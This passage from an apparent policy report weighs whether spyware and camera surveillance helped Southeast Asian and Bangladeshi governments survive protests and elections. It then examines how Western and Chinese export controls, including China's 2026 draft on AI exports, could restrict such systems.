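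In April 2018 the government signed a $1.5 million contract for a second system, for Special Branch, the police intelligence service, to use against opposition activists. Ganon and Ravet (2020) traced the deal through Israeli court documents in *Israeli Cyber Startup Senpai Helped Malaysia’s Corrupt Leader Spy on Opposition*. The supplier, Senpai Technologies, sold a program that collected posts from social networks, used fake profiles to draw people into conversation and compiled reports on them. Najib Razak, then prime minister, denied any part in the purchase. He said he had not been home minister and that Special Branch had chosen the software itself, according to Focus Malaysia's *‘I was not the home minister then,’ Najib says on spyware purchase*.

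The system probably came too late to affect the vote. In June 2019, more than a year after the signing, one of Senpai's founders was still proposing a trip to Kuala Lumpur to give the client tips on getting the most out of it. The government also had cruder tools, including a new law against fake news, which Freedom House blamed for a decline in internet freedom. In *Internet Censorship Monitoring 14th Malaysian General Elections* (2018), Yusof found that customers of two internet providers could not open an independent results website for a few hours on election night, after people had voted.

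*Four arenas* (Ostwald and Oliver 2020) attributes Barisan's defeat largely to splits in the elite. Najib was under suspicion over 1MDB, a state investment fund at the centre of a huge corruption scandal. He purged his deputy, Muhyiddin Yassin, and other critics from UMNO's leadership, and the former prime minister Mahathir Mohamad left to found a rival Malay party. In the northeast and in the peninsula's ethnically mixed districts, the results hardly changed from 2013. The opposition won because it gained seats in Malay-majority districts and on Borneo, mostly through parties that had broken away from UMNO. With its Borneo ally, it took 121 of 222 seats, and Barisan took 79.

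Najib did not need software to discover that Muhyiddin and Mahathir opposed him. Purging rivals protected him inside the party, but it also supplied the opposition with leaders whom many Malay voters trusted. In 2013 Barisan had lost the popular vote by four percentage points but still won a comfortable majority of seats, because constituencies varied so much in size. That advantage seems to have done more to keep it in power than any publicly known surveillance program.

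The surveillance contract outlasted the government that signed it. The 2019 email said the client's objectives had moved from "political investigations" towards crime and terrorism, and Senpai was hoping to sell the new government a second phase. Freedom House's *Freedom on the Net 2021* (2021) describes how a coalition including Barisan parties replaced that government without an election in February 2020. It was the second government to fall in under two years, this time because lawmakers changed sides.

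Barisan now sits in the cabinet of Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim. Its leader has been pressing for an early election since the coalition won heavily in the states of Johor and Negeri Sembilan, according to a November 2026 column on Malaysiakini's Tamil site. An ally of Anwar has told Barisan's ministers to resign if they have lost confidence in him, according to The Star's *No need to pressure PM to dissolve Parliament, says Gobind* (2026). Anwar must hold the election before February 2028 and has suggested a date around National Day in August 2027, according to The Star's *GE16 likely 'before or after' National Day 2027, says PM Anwar* (2026). It will be the first general election since Kuala Lumpur connected its 10,000 cameras.

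### Courts removed the opposition in Thailand and Cambodia

In Thailand, the threat to the government came from street protests. In 2020 tens of thousands of mostly young people demanded the resignation of Prime Minister Prayut Chan-o-cha, who had led the 2014 coup, and some broke a taboo by calling for limits on the monarchy. Pegasus spyware infected the phones of at least 30 people connected with the movement. By the end of 2021 the protests had shrunk, and Prayut was still in office.

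The spyware may have helped the authorities anticipate rallies or find out who was paying for them. But in the same months, the authorities also banned gatherings under pandemic rules, sent in riot police with water cannon and rubber bullets, and brought hundreds of prosecutions. Several of the infected phones belonged to famous protest leaders who announced their plans from a stage, so police could have arrested them without reading their messages, and often did.

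In May 2023 the Move Forward party, which had taken up many of the protesters' demands, won the most seats and more than 14 million votes, while Prayut's party finished far behind. Spyware on a few dozen phones could not stop millions of people from voting for the party in a secret ballot. The establishment kept it out of power by other means. A Senate chosen by the former junta stopped Move Forward's leader from becoming prime minister, and in August 2024 the Constitutional Court dissolved the party. Its successor, the People's Party, came second in the election of February 2026, behind the Bhumjaithai party of Prime Minister Anutin Charnvirakul. The nationalism stirred up by months of border fighting with Cambodia is a more obvious explanation for that result than surveillance.

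Whether Thailand's rulers stayed in power depends on who counts as a ruler. Prayut lost office at an election, but the army, the palace and the courts kept much of their power through published legal rules.

Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Sen, acted against a rising opposition before the 2018 general election. The Cambodia National Rescue Party won about 44 percent of the vote in local elections in June 2017. That September police arrested its leader, Kem Sokha, for treason, and the main public evidence was a video of a speech he had given in Australia four years earlier. In November the Supreme Court dissolved the party. The ruling party won every seat in the general election, and in 2023 Hun Sen handed the premiership to his son, Hun Manet.

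Phnom Penh's facial-recognition cameras arrived more than eight years after the court dissolved the party, so they cannot explain the dissolution. The decree of May 2018 cannot explain it either, because it came six months after the court's decision. That decree gave the government what Freedom House's *Freedom on the Net 2018* (2018) calls "excessive surveillance powers" over the internet. Older methods, such as informers and phone taps, may have helped the government earlier, but a government needs little investigation to dissolve a party with offices, members and a name on the ballot.

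Monitoring may matter more in keeping a new opposition from forming. In 2024 Cambodians began organising online against a development agreement with Laos and Vietnam, which many feared would cost the country land. Police arrested nearly 100 people for sharing opinions or mobilising over it, according to LICADHO. A rally planned for Phnom Penh that August did not happen, probably because of the arrests. A month later Hun Manet took Cambodia out of the agreement anyway, which removed the organisers' grievance. The organisers had been recruiting in public on social media, so an officer could have found them using only a phone.

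LICADHO has documented 30 more cases of people jailed for speech or activism in 2026. One of those jailed is Hem Channy, a former official of the dissolved party, who is serving seven years. Cambodia will hold local elections in 2027 and a national election in 2028, the first since the new cameras were installed.

### Crowds in Jakarta, Manila and Dhaka

On 25 August 2025 Indonesians began protesting outside parliament against a housing allowance for its members worth about ten times Jakarta's minimum wage. Three days later a police armoured vehicle ran over and killed Affan Kurniawan, a 21-year-old motorcycle taxi driver. Riots spread to several cities, and crowds burned regional parliament buildings and looted politicians' homes. At least ten people died.

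Indonesia's security services had bought surveillance tools well before the August 2025 protests. Amnesty International's *A Web of Surveillance* (2024) traced spyware sales to the country, and Ganon and Ravet list Indonesia among Senpai's customers. Neither source shows that the police used these tools during the protests. If they did, the tools were little help with a crowd that grew because of a death nobody had planned. President Prabowo Subianto calmed the protests partly by force and partly by making concessions. Police arrested thousands of people, and on 31 August Prabowo announced that parliament would withdraw some of its members' benefits. Most parties were also in his coalition, so no large group in parliament was trying to replace him.

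The Philippine protests a few weeks later were about stolen money for flood defences. Tens of thousands marched in Manila on 21 September 2025, the anniversary of the declaration of martial law in 1972. The most dangerous threat to President Ferdinand Marcos Jr. may have come from a few retired officers. General Romeo Brawner, the armed forces chief, told foreign correspondents that they had tried to persuade him to drop Marcos and let Vice President Sara Duterte take over (The PH Insider, *Coup Rumors True, AFP Chief Admits*). Brawner stayed loyal. The officers had approached him in person, so Marcos's safety depended on Brawner's decision rather than on cameras or language models.

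The Philippines does imprison activists, but mostly not in response to these protests. The rights group Karapatan counted 737 political detainees in June 2025, three months before the marches. Only 164 of them had been arrested under Marcos, according to *737 Held as Political Detainees, 164 Arrested Under Marcos Jr* (Ocampo, 2025). The rest had been arrested under earlier governments. There is no public evidence that surveillance decided how the marches ended. The government opened investigations into the corruption, which gave some of the marchers what they wanted.

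Both presidents outlasted the protests. In Bangladesh, outside the region, protests brought down Sheikh Hasina even though her government had a national centre for intercepting calls and internet traffic and had bought spyware from several foreign companies. She had ruled for 15 years when students began protesting in July 2024 against a quota that reserved government jobs for relatives of veterans of the 1971 war. Police and ruling party supporters attacked the students, and the protests turned into a revolt against her.

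The government knew who the protest leaders were. In late July, six student coordinators held by detectives appeared in a video calling off the protests. Others said the statement had been forced and kept protesting. The government also cut off the internet for days, which made it harder for protesters to organise but also stopped much of the traffic that its own monitoring centre was meant to read. The United Nations human rights office later estimated that as many as 1,400 people may have been killed. At the start of August, army commanders decided that their soldiers would not fire on civilians to enforce a curfew, and on 5 August Hasina fled to India. The opposition Bangladesh Nationalist Party won the next election, in February 2026.

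Police in Bangladesh identified the organisers, caught them and made them recant, which is what surveillance is supposed to make possible. This made little difference once people were protesting against the killing itself. Bangladesh is only one case, though, and a government with better software might have acted sooner.

### Myanmar's watched cities and its war

Myanmar's war shows how much intrusive monitoring can help control a hostile population, although the country is not a hybrid regime. The protests after the February 2021 coup were enormous, but soldiers ended most of them within months by shooting into the crowds. This was years before police began checking travellers against the monitoring system's database. Many survivors took up arms alongside ethnic armies that had fought the state for decades.

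The Assistance Association for Political Prisoners (AAPP) had counted 31,852 arrests since the coup by 31 August 2026, with 14,765 people still in jail, according to Minn Tent Bo's *Political Prisoners Face Torture, Corruption and Harsh Conditions in Burma’s Prisons* (2026). The number in jail was previously about 22,000, and the military did not release everyone who was removed from that count. AAPP's *Statement on the Update of Detained Political Prisoners* (2026) explains that the number fell because the group checked its list and moved nearly 8,000 people whose detention it could not confirm into a separate category.

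The count offers a rough test of whether the new system has increased arrests. AAPP's *Daily Briefing in Relation to the Military Coup* (2026) gives a total of 31,236 on 24 June, and the group added 616 arrests over the next 68 days, or about nine a day. Its average since the coup is about 16 a day. The early protests explain much of the higher average, and the group often hears of an arrest long after it happens. Still, the figures show no sign of a surge in political arrests. The military claimed far more, about 22 arrests a day in the spring of 2025, perhaps because it included deserters and ordinary suspects.

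Local counts are even harder to reconcile. An underground group recorded 166 arrests in Yangon between April and 13 July 2026, most of them for reasons it could not confirm, according to Burma News International's *Myanmar Junta Escalates Arbitrary Arrests in Yangon Ahead of New Conscription Cycle* (2026). Burma News International's *More than 2,000 civilians arrested by Myanmar junta in Yangon* gives a one-year total in its title that works out to several times as many arrests per month. Some of these people were wanted by name, but no database was needed for the arrests that witnesses described in July, when men in vans seized young people at random to conscript them.

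The war went badly for Myanmar's military at first and has since gone somewhat better. By the middle of 2026 the military had lost 101 towns since the coup and retaken 22, according to *MAF’s Offensives Expand into FDI Territories* (2026), by the Myanmar research institute ISP-Myanmar. It had recovered about 24,000 square kilometres, just under 9 percent of the land it had lost. On those figures, it still did not control roughly 248,000 square kilometres, or about 37 percent of the country. ISP-Myanmar's *Regime Loses Control of an Estimated 38 Percent of Territory* (2026) gave a slightly higher share for the end of 2025.

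Other estimates differ widely. Myanmar Peace Monitor's *The Junta’s Campaign to Recapture Resistance-Controlled Towns* (2026) counts 17 towns retaken by mid-May, while ACLED's *Myanmar outlook* (2026) gives about 27 by July. Asia Times cites a 2025 study in which armed opponents held up to half the country and the military only a quarter, leaving a quarter that nobody firmly controlled. A simpler measure is the number of townships where the military held voting in its own election, which International IDEA put at only 236 of 330.

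Neither side has broken through since. In November state media announced that the army had captured a resistance headquarters and ten other bases in the south, according to ABC News' *Myanmar army seizes key resistance HQ and bases held by opposition* (2026). Radio Free Asia reported that two resistance organisations denied this and said the weapons on display were not theirs. Two weeks later Kachin fighters cut a military supply route from Mandalay, according to DVB's *KIA seizes regime outpost in northern Shan State* (2026). RSIS, a Singapore research school, estimated that the Arakan Army held about 90 percent of the western state of Rakhine by late 2025. A three-month offensive there has achieved little, according to the headline of Myanmar Now's *Three months into its all-out counteroffensive, the Myanmar junta makes little headway* (2026).

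The places where the military watches people most closely are mostly less violent. ACLED ranks 18 states and regions by their share of political violence, and between January and July 2026 Yangon came 16th and the capital, Naypyidaw, 17th. The cameras may not be the reason, since both cities were military strongholds before the cameras were installed, and garrisons and checkpoints keep fighters away with or without surveillance technology. Mandalay Region is an exception. The 1,657 reported arrests made using the system in the spring of 2025 probably took place there, yet the region ranked third for violence because much of the fighting is in the countryside around the city.

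Guerrillas still attack in Yangon. Burma News International's *Surge in arbitrary arrests and guest list inspections in Yangon* mentions an attack on soldiers there in March 2026. Frontier Myanmar's *‘This small flame’* describes a core of urban fighters worn down by mass arrests and also short of money. Police work has probably made the cities safer for the generals, but nobody can say how large a part surveillance plays in it.

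The military's recent gains have more visible causes than surveillance. Airstrikes, increasingly guided by scouting drones, were its most frequent tactic in 2025, according to The Star's *Junta regains ground with drones, ‘human waves’* (2025). The military recovered three of the 22 towns through Chinese mediation, without a direct offensive, ISP-Myanmar found. In northern Shan State, it relied on both Chinese pressure and large numbers of conscripts, according to Burma News International's *Junta retakes 11.3 percent of lost northern Shan State territories*.

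Surveillance could plausibly affect the war through conscription, since the household checks in Yangon also turn up recruits. But ACLED reports that surveillance and conscription arrests encourage young people to leave the country, which shrinks both the pool of recruits and the economy that pays for the war. It expects the military to keep the upper hand for some months without winning decisively.

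### More arrests, fewer protests and longer rule

People who say that surveillance "works" may mean that police catch more opponents, that fewer people protest, or that the ruler stays in power longer. The cases support some of these claims better than others.

| Case | Arrests linked to surveillance | Protest or resistance | The ruling group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia, 2018 | None documented | Street protest was not the main threat | Lost the election |
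| Thailand, 2020–21 | Spyware confirmed, its role in arrests unknown | Shrank by late 2021 | Prayut lost in 2023; army, courts and palace kept much of their power |
| Indonesia, 2025 | Thousands of arrests, role of surveillance unknown | Subsided after force and concessions | Stayed |
| Philippines, 2025 | None documented | Did not topple the president | Stayed |
| Cambodia, since 2017 | Many arrests over online posts | Police prevented a planned rally in 2024 | Stayed |
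| Myanmar, since 2021 | Checkpoint arrests from a digital watchlist | Cities mostly quiet, war elsewhere | Stayed, without much of the country |
| Bangladesh, 2024 | Police held known organisers | Grew until the government fell | Fell |

The evidence is strongest on arrests. Myanmar's checkpoints caught people whom local officers would not have recognised, and Cambodian police have jailed people for what they posted. Burma News International's *HRM submission to UN says Myanmar junta building ‘digital dictatorship’* reports that digital surveillance was the main evidence in many of Myanmar's prosecutions, although it gives no number. Cambodia's arrests, though, depend as much on loosely worded laws as on surveillance equipment.

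Cambodia in 2024 offers the strongest evidence that surveillance reduces protest, because the arrests came just before a rally with a set date and place. The evidence from Thailand is weaker, since the pandemic and the riot police affected the same crowds at the same time. Bangladesh suggests the opposite, perhaps because of timing. Arrests can stop a protest that a few dozen people are still organising, but they can make unrest worse once a crowd is angry about the police.

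None of the cases shows that surveillance kept a government in power longer. The governments that survived had a loyal army, a dissolved opposition, a large coalition or a powerful neighbour, and any of these could have kept them in power on its own. The two that fell, in Malaysia and Bangladesh, had also bought surveillance equipment. This fits the statistical finding that digital repression is associated with fewer protests but has no reliable link with government survival. Surveillance may still have had a small effect. If monitoring had raised Prabowo's chance of staying in power through August 2025 from 90 to 93 percent, the public record would look the same.

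### The crises that never happened

A comparison of famous crises could miss the cases in which surveillance worked best, because it leaves out governments that never had a crisis. Singapore's ruling party has governed since 1959 and Vietnam's has no legal rival, and neither has faced a recent uprising that could test its surveillance. If Vietnamese police use monitoring to stop protests while only a few people are discussing them, the country looks the same as one where nobody wanted to protest. Prosperity, fear of prison and a well-organised party could also produce this calm.

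Secrecy also distorts the list. The public learned about Malaysia's spyware from a hacker, and about its Special Branch contract because Senpai's founders fell out over the company and went to court. Thai activists found out after researchers examined their phones. Amnesty warns that spyware leaves so few traces that unlawful use is extremely hard to detect. Outsiders' knowledge of each country therefore depends partly on whether someone happened to leak information, sue or inspect a phone. An empty cell in the table may mean that a government did not spy on its opponents, or that it was not caught.

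Governments also have reasons to exaggerate how well their surveillance works. A police chief who has spent a large budget on cameras wants credit for calm streets, and a junta wants its enemies to think it sees everything. The most useful evidence would be a dated police file showing that officers learned of a protest only through monitoring and then prevented it. Cambodia's 2024 arrests come closest among these cases, but the organisers had posted their plans publicly.

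## Can export controls keep surveillance systems out?

Export controls apply to the seller. A supplier in Texas or Paris must obey American or European law, so its government can refuse it permission to ship to police in Bangkok or Phnom Penh, even though the police are not bound by that law. The controls matter for camera networks, firewalls and spyware, which governments in the region often buy abroad. They could not have prevented Cambodia's arrests over public posts, which required little more than a phone.

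### What triggers a control

The Wassenaar Arrangement, founded in 1996, is a group of 42 countries that agree on lists of weapons and of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military or security uses. A product's technical design determines whether it is listed. In 2013 the members added software for planting and controlling spyware, and systems that monitor internet traffic on a national scale. The internet entry covers a system only if it analyses and indexes the contents of traffic and is also designed to search for particular people and map their contacts. Equipment that only recognises and blocks VPNs would probably fall outside it, and facial recognition has no entry.

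The Wassenaar control lists have no legal force in a member country until it writes them into its own law. China, Israel and all Southeast Asian countries are outside the group, though Israel follows the lists voluntarily. Members decide by consensus, which gives Russia a veto. Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the group has struggled to agree on additions, and the United States and the EU have put newer technologies, such as quantum computers, on their own lists instead. The group is unlikely to add an entry for AI surveillance soon.

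The EU's 2021 dual-use regulation makes the Wassenaar entries binding on European exporters. For unlisted cyber-surveillance products, Article 5 adds an end-use control, a rule triggered by what the buyer will do with the product. An exporter needs a licence if its national authority warns it that the buyer may use the product for internal repression or serious violations of human rights. If an exporter discovers such a purpose through its own checks, it must tell the authority, which then decides whether to require a licence.

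The Council of the European Union's *Guidelines on the export of cyber-surveillance items under Article 5* (2024) explain which products Article 5 covers. The definition, quoted by the trade journal WorldECR (2024), covers only items "specially designed to enable the covert surveillance of natural persons". Products for billing, marketing or network security are generally exempt. The law firm Hughes Hubbard lists facial recognition, location trackers and video surveillance among the products that need particular care, and the Stockholm research institute SIPRI thinks the control might also cover deep packet inspection.

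Lawyers could argue either way about whether a Safe City system meets the "covert" test. Cambodia held a ceremony for its police cameras, and anyone in Phnom Penh can see them on poles, but a passer-by cannot tell whether the software is comparing her face with a watchlist or whose names are on it.

A buyer's intent is also hard to prove. CDT, an American digital rights group, objected to a draft of the guidelines because it would let an exporter accept a government's claim of a legitimate purpose, even in a country known for mass surveillance. Hybrid regimes can easily make such claims, which are often partly true. Kuala Lumpur's police, for example, use their cameras to look for thieves. An exporter would have to judge what the same police might do before an election, possibly under a different minister.

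The United States has no equivalent of Article 5. Its product controls on cyber-surveillance cover only items on the multilateral lists, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *Guidelines on the Export of Cyber-surveillance Items Under Article 5*. In July 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a wider control on facial recognition, but had not adopted it when the Biden administration left office six months later.

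Washington relies more on the Entity List, which names companies instead of products. CNBC Africa's *US removes Sandvine from trade restriction list after corporate reforms* explains that a listed company cannot receive American goods or technology without a special licence, which officials would probably refuse. According to Cui's *Facts and Analysis of the Recent U.S.–China Dispute over Export Controls*, the Commerce Department extended the list in September 2025 to any company at least half owned by listed ones, to make it harder to evade through subsidiaries. The department suspended the extension that November for one year as part of a trade truce with China.

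Targeted sanctions go further than the Entity List because they can freeze a supplier's assets and forbid banks and companies to deal with it at all. The US Treasury imposed them on the spyware group Intellexa and two people behind it in March 2024. In December 2025 it lifted sanctions on three people linked to the group. Sanctions can also target a country. Since 2018 the EU has required a licence to sell internet or telephone monitoring equipment to Myanmar.

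### Hikvision and Dahua kept selling

In October 2019, the United States put the Chinese companies Hikvision and Dahua, the world's two largest makers of surveillance cameras, on the Entity List for their part in the repression of Uyghurs in Xinjiang. The listing restricts what they can buy from American suppliers, but does not bar them from selling cameras to the police in Manila or Jakarta.

Hikvision's revenue still rose from about 58 billion yuan in 2019 to about 89 billion in 2023. Most of its sales are in China, so the total is weak evidence about Southeast Asia, and the company might have grown faster without the listing. But the growth shows that it could still supply cameras. Camera makers can buy ordinary image chips from several Asian suppliers. American processors for the servers that analyse the video are harder to replace, so any loss of quality probably appeared first in the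 analysis.

No Southeast Asian government is known to have gone without cameras because of the listing. Some may have paid more or received slower servers, but finding out would require comparing contracts for similar equipment before and after 2019, and governments in the region rarely publish them in enough detail. Other American measures, such as the ban on federal agencies buying the two companies' equipment, protect American networks but not people under surveillance in Southeast Asia.

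### Sandvine left, and its customers stayed

In February 2024, the United States added Sandvine, a Canadian company that sold deep packet inspection equipment, to its Entity List. It had accused Sandvine of supplying the Egyptian government, which used the technology to block news sites and target political figures and human rights activists (Export Compliance Daily, 2024). The listing followed years of campaigning by digital rights groups and had quick results.

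Sandvine announced that it would sell its technology only in democratic countries (Sandvine, 2024). By October 2024 it had replaced its leadership and left 32 countries that the US Commerce Department considered undemocratic, and it was leaving 24 more, according to BIS, the department's export control bureau. The department removed Sandvine from the Entity List on 21 October. Matthew Borman, a department official, called this an example of how the list can "shape corporate behavior in favor of human rights".

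Sandvine was unusually easy to pressure because it needed American technology and had customers in rich democracies who could leave, so being put on the US Entity List threatened its survival. The same listing only inconvenienced Hikvision, which has a huge home market and a government that wants it to succeed.

Access Now's *Proceed with caution* (2024) welcomed Sandvine's reforms but warned against removing companies from the list too early. The warning was reasonable, because the department removed Sandvine eight months after listing it, giving up its main leverage while the company still had 24 countries to leave. A promise to sell only to democracies is also least clear for hybrid regimes. EIU classifies Thailand and Singapore as flawed democracies, while V-Dem classifies both as electoral autocracies, so a company could justify either selling to them or refusing.

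It is much less clear what the customers did next. Nobody seems to have published a survey showing which of the 56 countries lost the ability to inspect traffic, which kept the old equipment running and which bought a replacement. The best-known case is Pakistan, where Geedge followed Sandvine as supplier and the firewall became more centralised.

Critics of export controls often cite this kind of replacement, but the United States' listing of Sandvine cannot have caused Pakistan's switch to Geedge, which started work there in 2023, before the listing. Campaigners' pressure may have contributed to Sandvine's departure, or Pakistan may have wanted a stronger system anyway. The case does show that a government with enough money can replace a Western supplier and lose little or nothing. It does not show whether a poorer government could do the same without Chinese credit.

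Export controls on spyware suppliers usually come after the spyware has been used. When the United States listed Israel's NSO Group in November 2021, operators of its Pegasus spyware had been infecting Thai activists' phones for about a year, and the protests those activists led had shrunk. A listing usually follows years of investigation by outsiders, who have to find the victims first. It can limit the supplier's later sales but does little for the people whose phones led to the discovery.

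### European parts in a Chinese firewall

Geedge's leaked files show several links between its firewall and Europe, and existing export controls would have covered few of them. If the French company Thales is right that its product played no part in the surveillance functions, it sold Geedge ordinary commercial software. The sale would have needed a licence only if Thales had learned, from the French authorities or its own checks, that the software was a cyber-surveillance item meant for repression.

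If France had blocked the export of the Thales product, Myanmar would still have had its firewall. Thales says Geedge's software could run without the product, so Geedge might have lost a few weeks finding or writing a substitute.

Export controls generally exempt published software, so they did not cover the open-source databases that Geedge used. They also did not cover the British, Norwegian and Danish development funds' investments in Frontiir, a Myanmar internet provider. Those funds' governments could have attached conditions to the money or told the funds to sell. Japan's KDDI and Sumitomo were in a similar position as partners of the state operator, MPT. Myanmar's military is not known to have lost a capability or changed supplier because of a European or Japanese decision in any of these cases.

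The EU's rule on monitoring equipment for Myanmar probably had an effect, though most of it is hard to see. A European company that wanted to sell the junta a complete firewall would have needed a licence and almost certainly would not have got one. The military bought from China, and may have done so even without the rule, given its ties with Beijing and the Chinese company's experience of censoring a whole country.

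### What China proposes to control

Most Western rules do not apply to Chinese suppliers, so China's own controls could matter more to Southeast Asia than any of these. On 16 October 2026 China's commerce ministry (2026) and its science ministry proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's catalogue of banned and restricted technology exports. Of these, 23 concern AI, including large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing. The public could comment until 15 November. Until a final version takes effect, exporters must register before they transfer ownership of a listed technology abroad, license it for use there or sell control of it to a foreign owner.

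China's draft export controls set high thresholds. *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (Rong Zhihui, 2026), a Chinese magazine article, explains that the draft would restrict the core technology of any model that was trained with at least 10²⁶ calculations, has at least two trillion parameters, or ranks among the ten most capable in the world. The draft would also restrict models trained on data that China classes as important, and ban the export of models trained on its more sensitive "core" data.

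Three Chinese models, Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and ERNIE 5.0, have more than two trillion parameters. But the draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source release or academic papers, so Rong expects the published versions of Kimi and Qwen to be exempt. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters and ranks in the top ten, would also be exempt because anyone can already download it. The exemption does not cover ERNIE 5.0, which is closed.

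China's draft export controls treat selling a service differently from handing over technology. Customers abroad could still use a restricted model through a website, an app or a programming interface, which lets their software send requests to the developer's computers. Installing the model on a customer's computers abroad would count as an export. A Chinese company that ran the model abroad on its own cloud could get an automatic licence, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026).

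An interior ministry in Southeast Asia would have little trouble with these rules. It could query ERNIE 5.0, the closed model, over the internet, or download Kimi K3 and run it on its own servers. The licence requirement would apply if it wanted to run ERNIE 5.0 on those servers, perhaps to keep its searches secret from the developer. It could also buy any number of cameras, because the controls do not cover products made with the listed technologies, according to the commerce ministry's spokesperson.

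New open releases also look fairly safe for now. On 22 October, six days after the draft came out, an account affiliated with state television said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed the registration needed to release models openly and license them abroad (*China won't stop its AI from going global*, 2026). *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, found that most Chinese AI companies publish their models' weights, and that users of one download site had already built more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen.

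Foreign access to Chinese AI models could narrow. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) cites a July Reuters report that Chinese officials had discussed with several companies whether to restrict foreign access to the country's most advanced models. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) reports that leaders of Chinese AI companies told visitors to a Shanghai conference that the government had not pressed them to close their models. If Beijing did press them, a police agency abroad would not get the next model but would keep the ones it already had.

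### Why the Chinese rules do not protect people abroad

The ministry gives two main reasons for controlling AI. The first is to keep AI secure and under human control, and its main example of the risk is software that writes malicious code and could attack power grids, defence systems or government networks. The second is to encourage open and shared development. Neither the ministry's announcement nor its spokesperson's answers mention the rights of people in the importing country.

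Economic interest is another motive for China's export controls. *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), an article in the state newspaper Global Times, quotes the trade scholar Cui Fan as saying that the export-control catalogue safeguards the country's economic and technological interests. The addition of battery manufacturing in July 2025 supports this reading. CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025), a translation by a Georgetown University research centre, described it as a sign that China was confident it led the world in the field.

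The triggers fit these aims. A model's size, its rank and the origin of its training data show how valuable it is to China or how much it might reveal about China, but not whether a buyer will use it on opposition parties. The Chinese threshold is 250 times the parameter count of Llama 3.1 8B, the small model that ChatGPT users specified for a protest-monitoring tool. Exporters have to state the intended use when they register, so officials could in principle refuse a sale to an abusive police force, but the announcement doesn't instruct them to.

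Some of the draft rules could still limit surveillance exports unintentionally. According to Global Times, the draft would restrict exports of voiceprint recognition, which identifies people by their voices. It would also ban the export of high-performance AI agents built mainly for defence or core government work. If a Chinese company developed an agent for Chinese police, officials might block its transfer to Cambodia. They would be doing so to keep foreigners from learning about a Chinese state system, and they might well allow the export of a simpler version.

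China also promises its partners easier exports. Members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, a China-led body with 29 founding signatories and no major Western democracy, will get extra help with the technology transfers they need for joint projects.

### Where could a refusal work?

A surveillance system needs several things from abroad, and a supplier's government could withhold any of them. The buyer's options would then vary widely depending on which one was withheld.

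| Point of control | Who could refuse | What the buyer could do |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras | Governments of camera-making countries, mainly China | Buy another brand and keep those already installed |
| Chips | The United States and its allies | Use a few chips, older ones or rented ones |
| Recognition software | The developer's government | Change developer and often keep the cameras |
| Model weights | The developer's government, before release | Download a model that is already public |
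| Cloud access | The developer, the cloud company or their governments | Run a weaker model on its own computers |
| Maintenance and training | The supplier and its government | Find another contractor, or let the system get worse |

Controls on chips work best against buyers who need thousands of them. In January 2025 the Biden administration announced a worldwide licensing system for advanced AI chips (Caixin Global, 2025), which the Trump administration rescinded that May. Even those rules would have let buyers in most countries order the equivalent of about 1,700 top chips a year without a licence. A ministry reading ten million posts a day with a small model needs only a few chips. China's draft has a similar gap, since its limits on computing clusters start at 10,000 chips. Rong writes that a Chinese company would need a licence to export a complete centre of that size to Southeast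 Asia. Such a centre could train large models and is far more than a police department needs to read Facebook posts.

Model weights are the hardest to control, because a government can block their release but cannot recall them afterward. Cameras are nearly as hard to control because so many companies make them. Recognition software is a better target in principle, because it has fewer good developers and a system needs new versions as cameras and databases change. But the best-known Chinese developers have been on the Entity List since 2019, and China still sells more surveillance AI abroad than any other country.

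Export controls look most promising when applied to maintenance. A buyer pays for cameras once but needs updates for years, so the supplier's government gets many chances to intervene, including after a coup or a rigged election. The EU counts software sent over the internet as an export, so an update can need a licence, as a server can. Myanmar's firewall depends on updates from Geedge, but Geedge is a Chinese company, and the Chinese government has shown no wish to stop them.

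Even then, a withdrawal would not shut down every system. Kuala Lumpur's cameras would keep recording, and a searchable register would keep matching names as long as someone could keep the servers running. Myanmar's checkpoint arrests depended mostly on a register that its own immigration staff had typed in, and export controls cannot restrict that.

### Delay, or a gift to competitors?

Supporters of export controls can argue that they delay surveillance systems, even if they do not keep them out. Refusing an export licence can force a government to find a new supplier, test its equipment and retrain staff. Even with no parliament to answer to, Myanmar's military needed almost two years to get from Geedge's first demonstration to nationwide blocking.

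In a hybrid regime, a delay of that length can outlast the government that ordered the system. Malaysia's next election may come in August 2027. If a government there ordered a monitoring system in January and lost its supplier in April, the replacement would probably not be working by polling day. The next government might cancel the order, or at least have to defend it. A closed autocracy that loses two years can finish the system later. This seems to be the best practical argument for controls in the region, although there is no documented case of a delay changing an election. Malaysia's Special Branch also bought its system too late in 2018 without export controls causing the delay.

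Higher prices are less of an obstacle. Even if losing a supplier raised the price of the median Chinese contract by half, the buyer would pay about $11 million more. That could stop a city police force, but it would not stop a national government that felt threatened, which is when governments tend to buy this equipment.

Opponents reply that if one company refuses a sale, a less scrupulous supplier will get the contract. In the trade database that Beraja and colleagues compiled, American companies made about 9 percent of the surveillance AI deals with autocracies and weak democracies, so a ban by Washington alone would not affect the rest. The replacement supplier may also be worse for citizens. Courts, journalists and investors can find out what a Canadian company sold and hold it to account, but a Chinese company faces much less scrutiny from all three unless its files leak.

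The same database weakens this objection, because China made only about a quarter of those deals. If the United States, the EU, Japan, Israel and the other exporters all refused the same buyers, they could affect most of the market, and Chinese companies might raise their prices without that competition. So far these countries have not agreed on which buyers to refuse. Thailand, Indonesia and the Philippines are trading partners, and in some cases military allies, of the countries that would have to refuse them, and all three can truthfully say they hold elections.

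Governments can also justify export controls on grounds that do not depend on their effect. Sandvine's customers in Egypt might have found another way to block the news, but an American or European government can still decide that its own companies should not do it for them. This argument is sound but limited, because the controls would spare the exporting country from complicity, but an activist in Cairo or Bangkok would notice a difference only if the replacement came late or worked badly.

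## Can AI developers stop their models being used for surveillance?

A developer that runs its model on its own servers can refuse to serve a police ministry, and it doesn't need an export licence or a court order to do so. It can also cut the ministry off later, because every request passes through those servers. The big American developers have all published rules that restrict surveillance. These rules protect people only if the developer notices a breach and the ministry cannot do the same work with a downloaded model.

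### What the rules forbid

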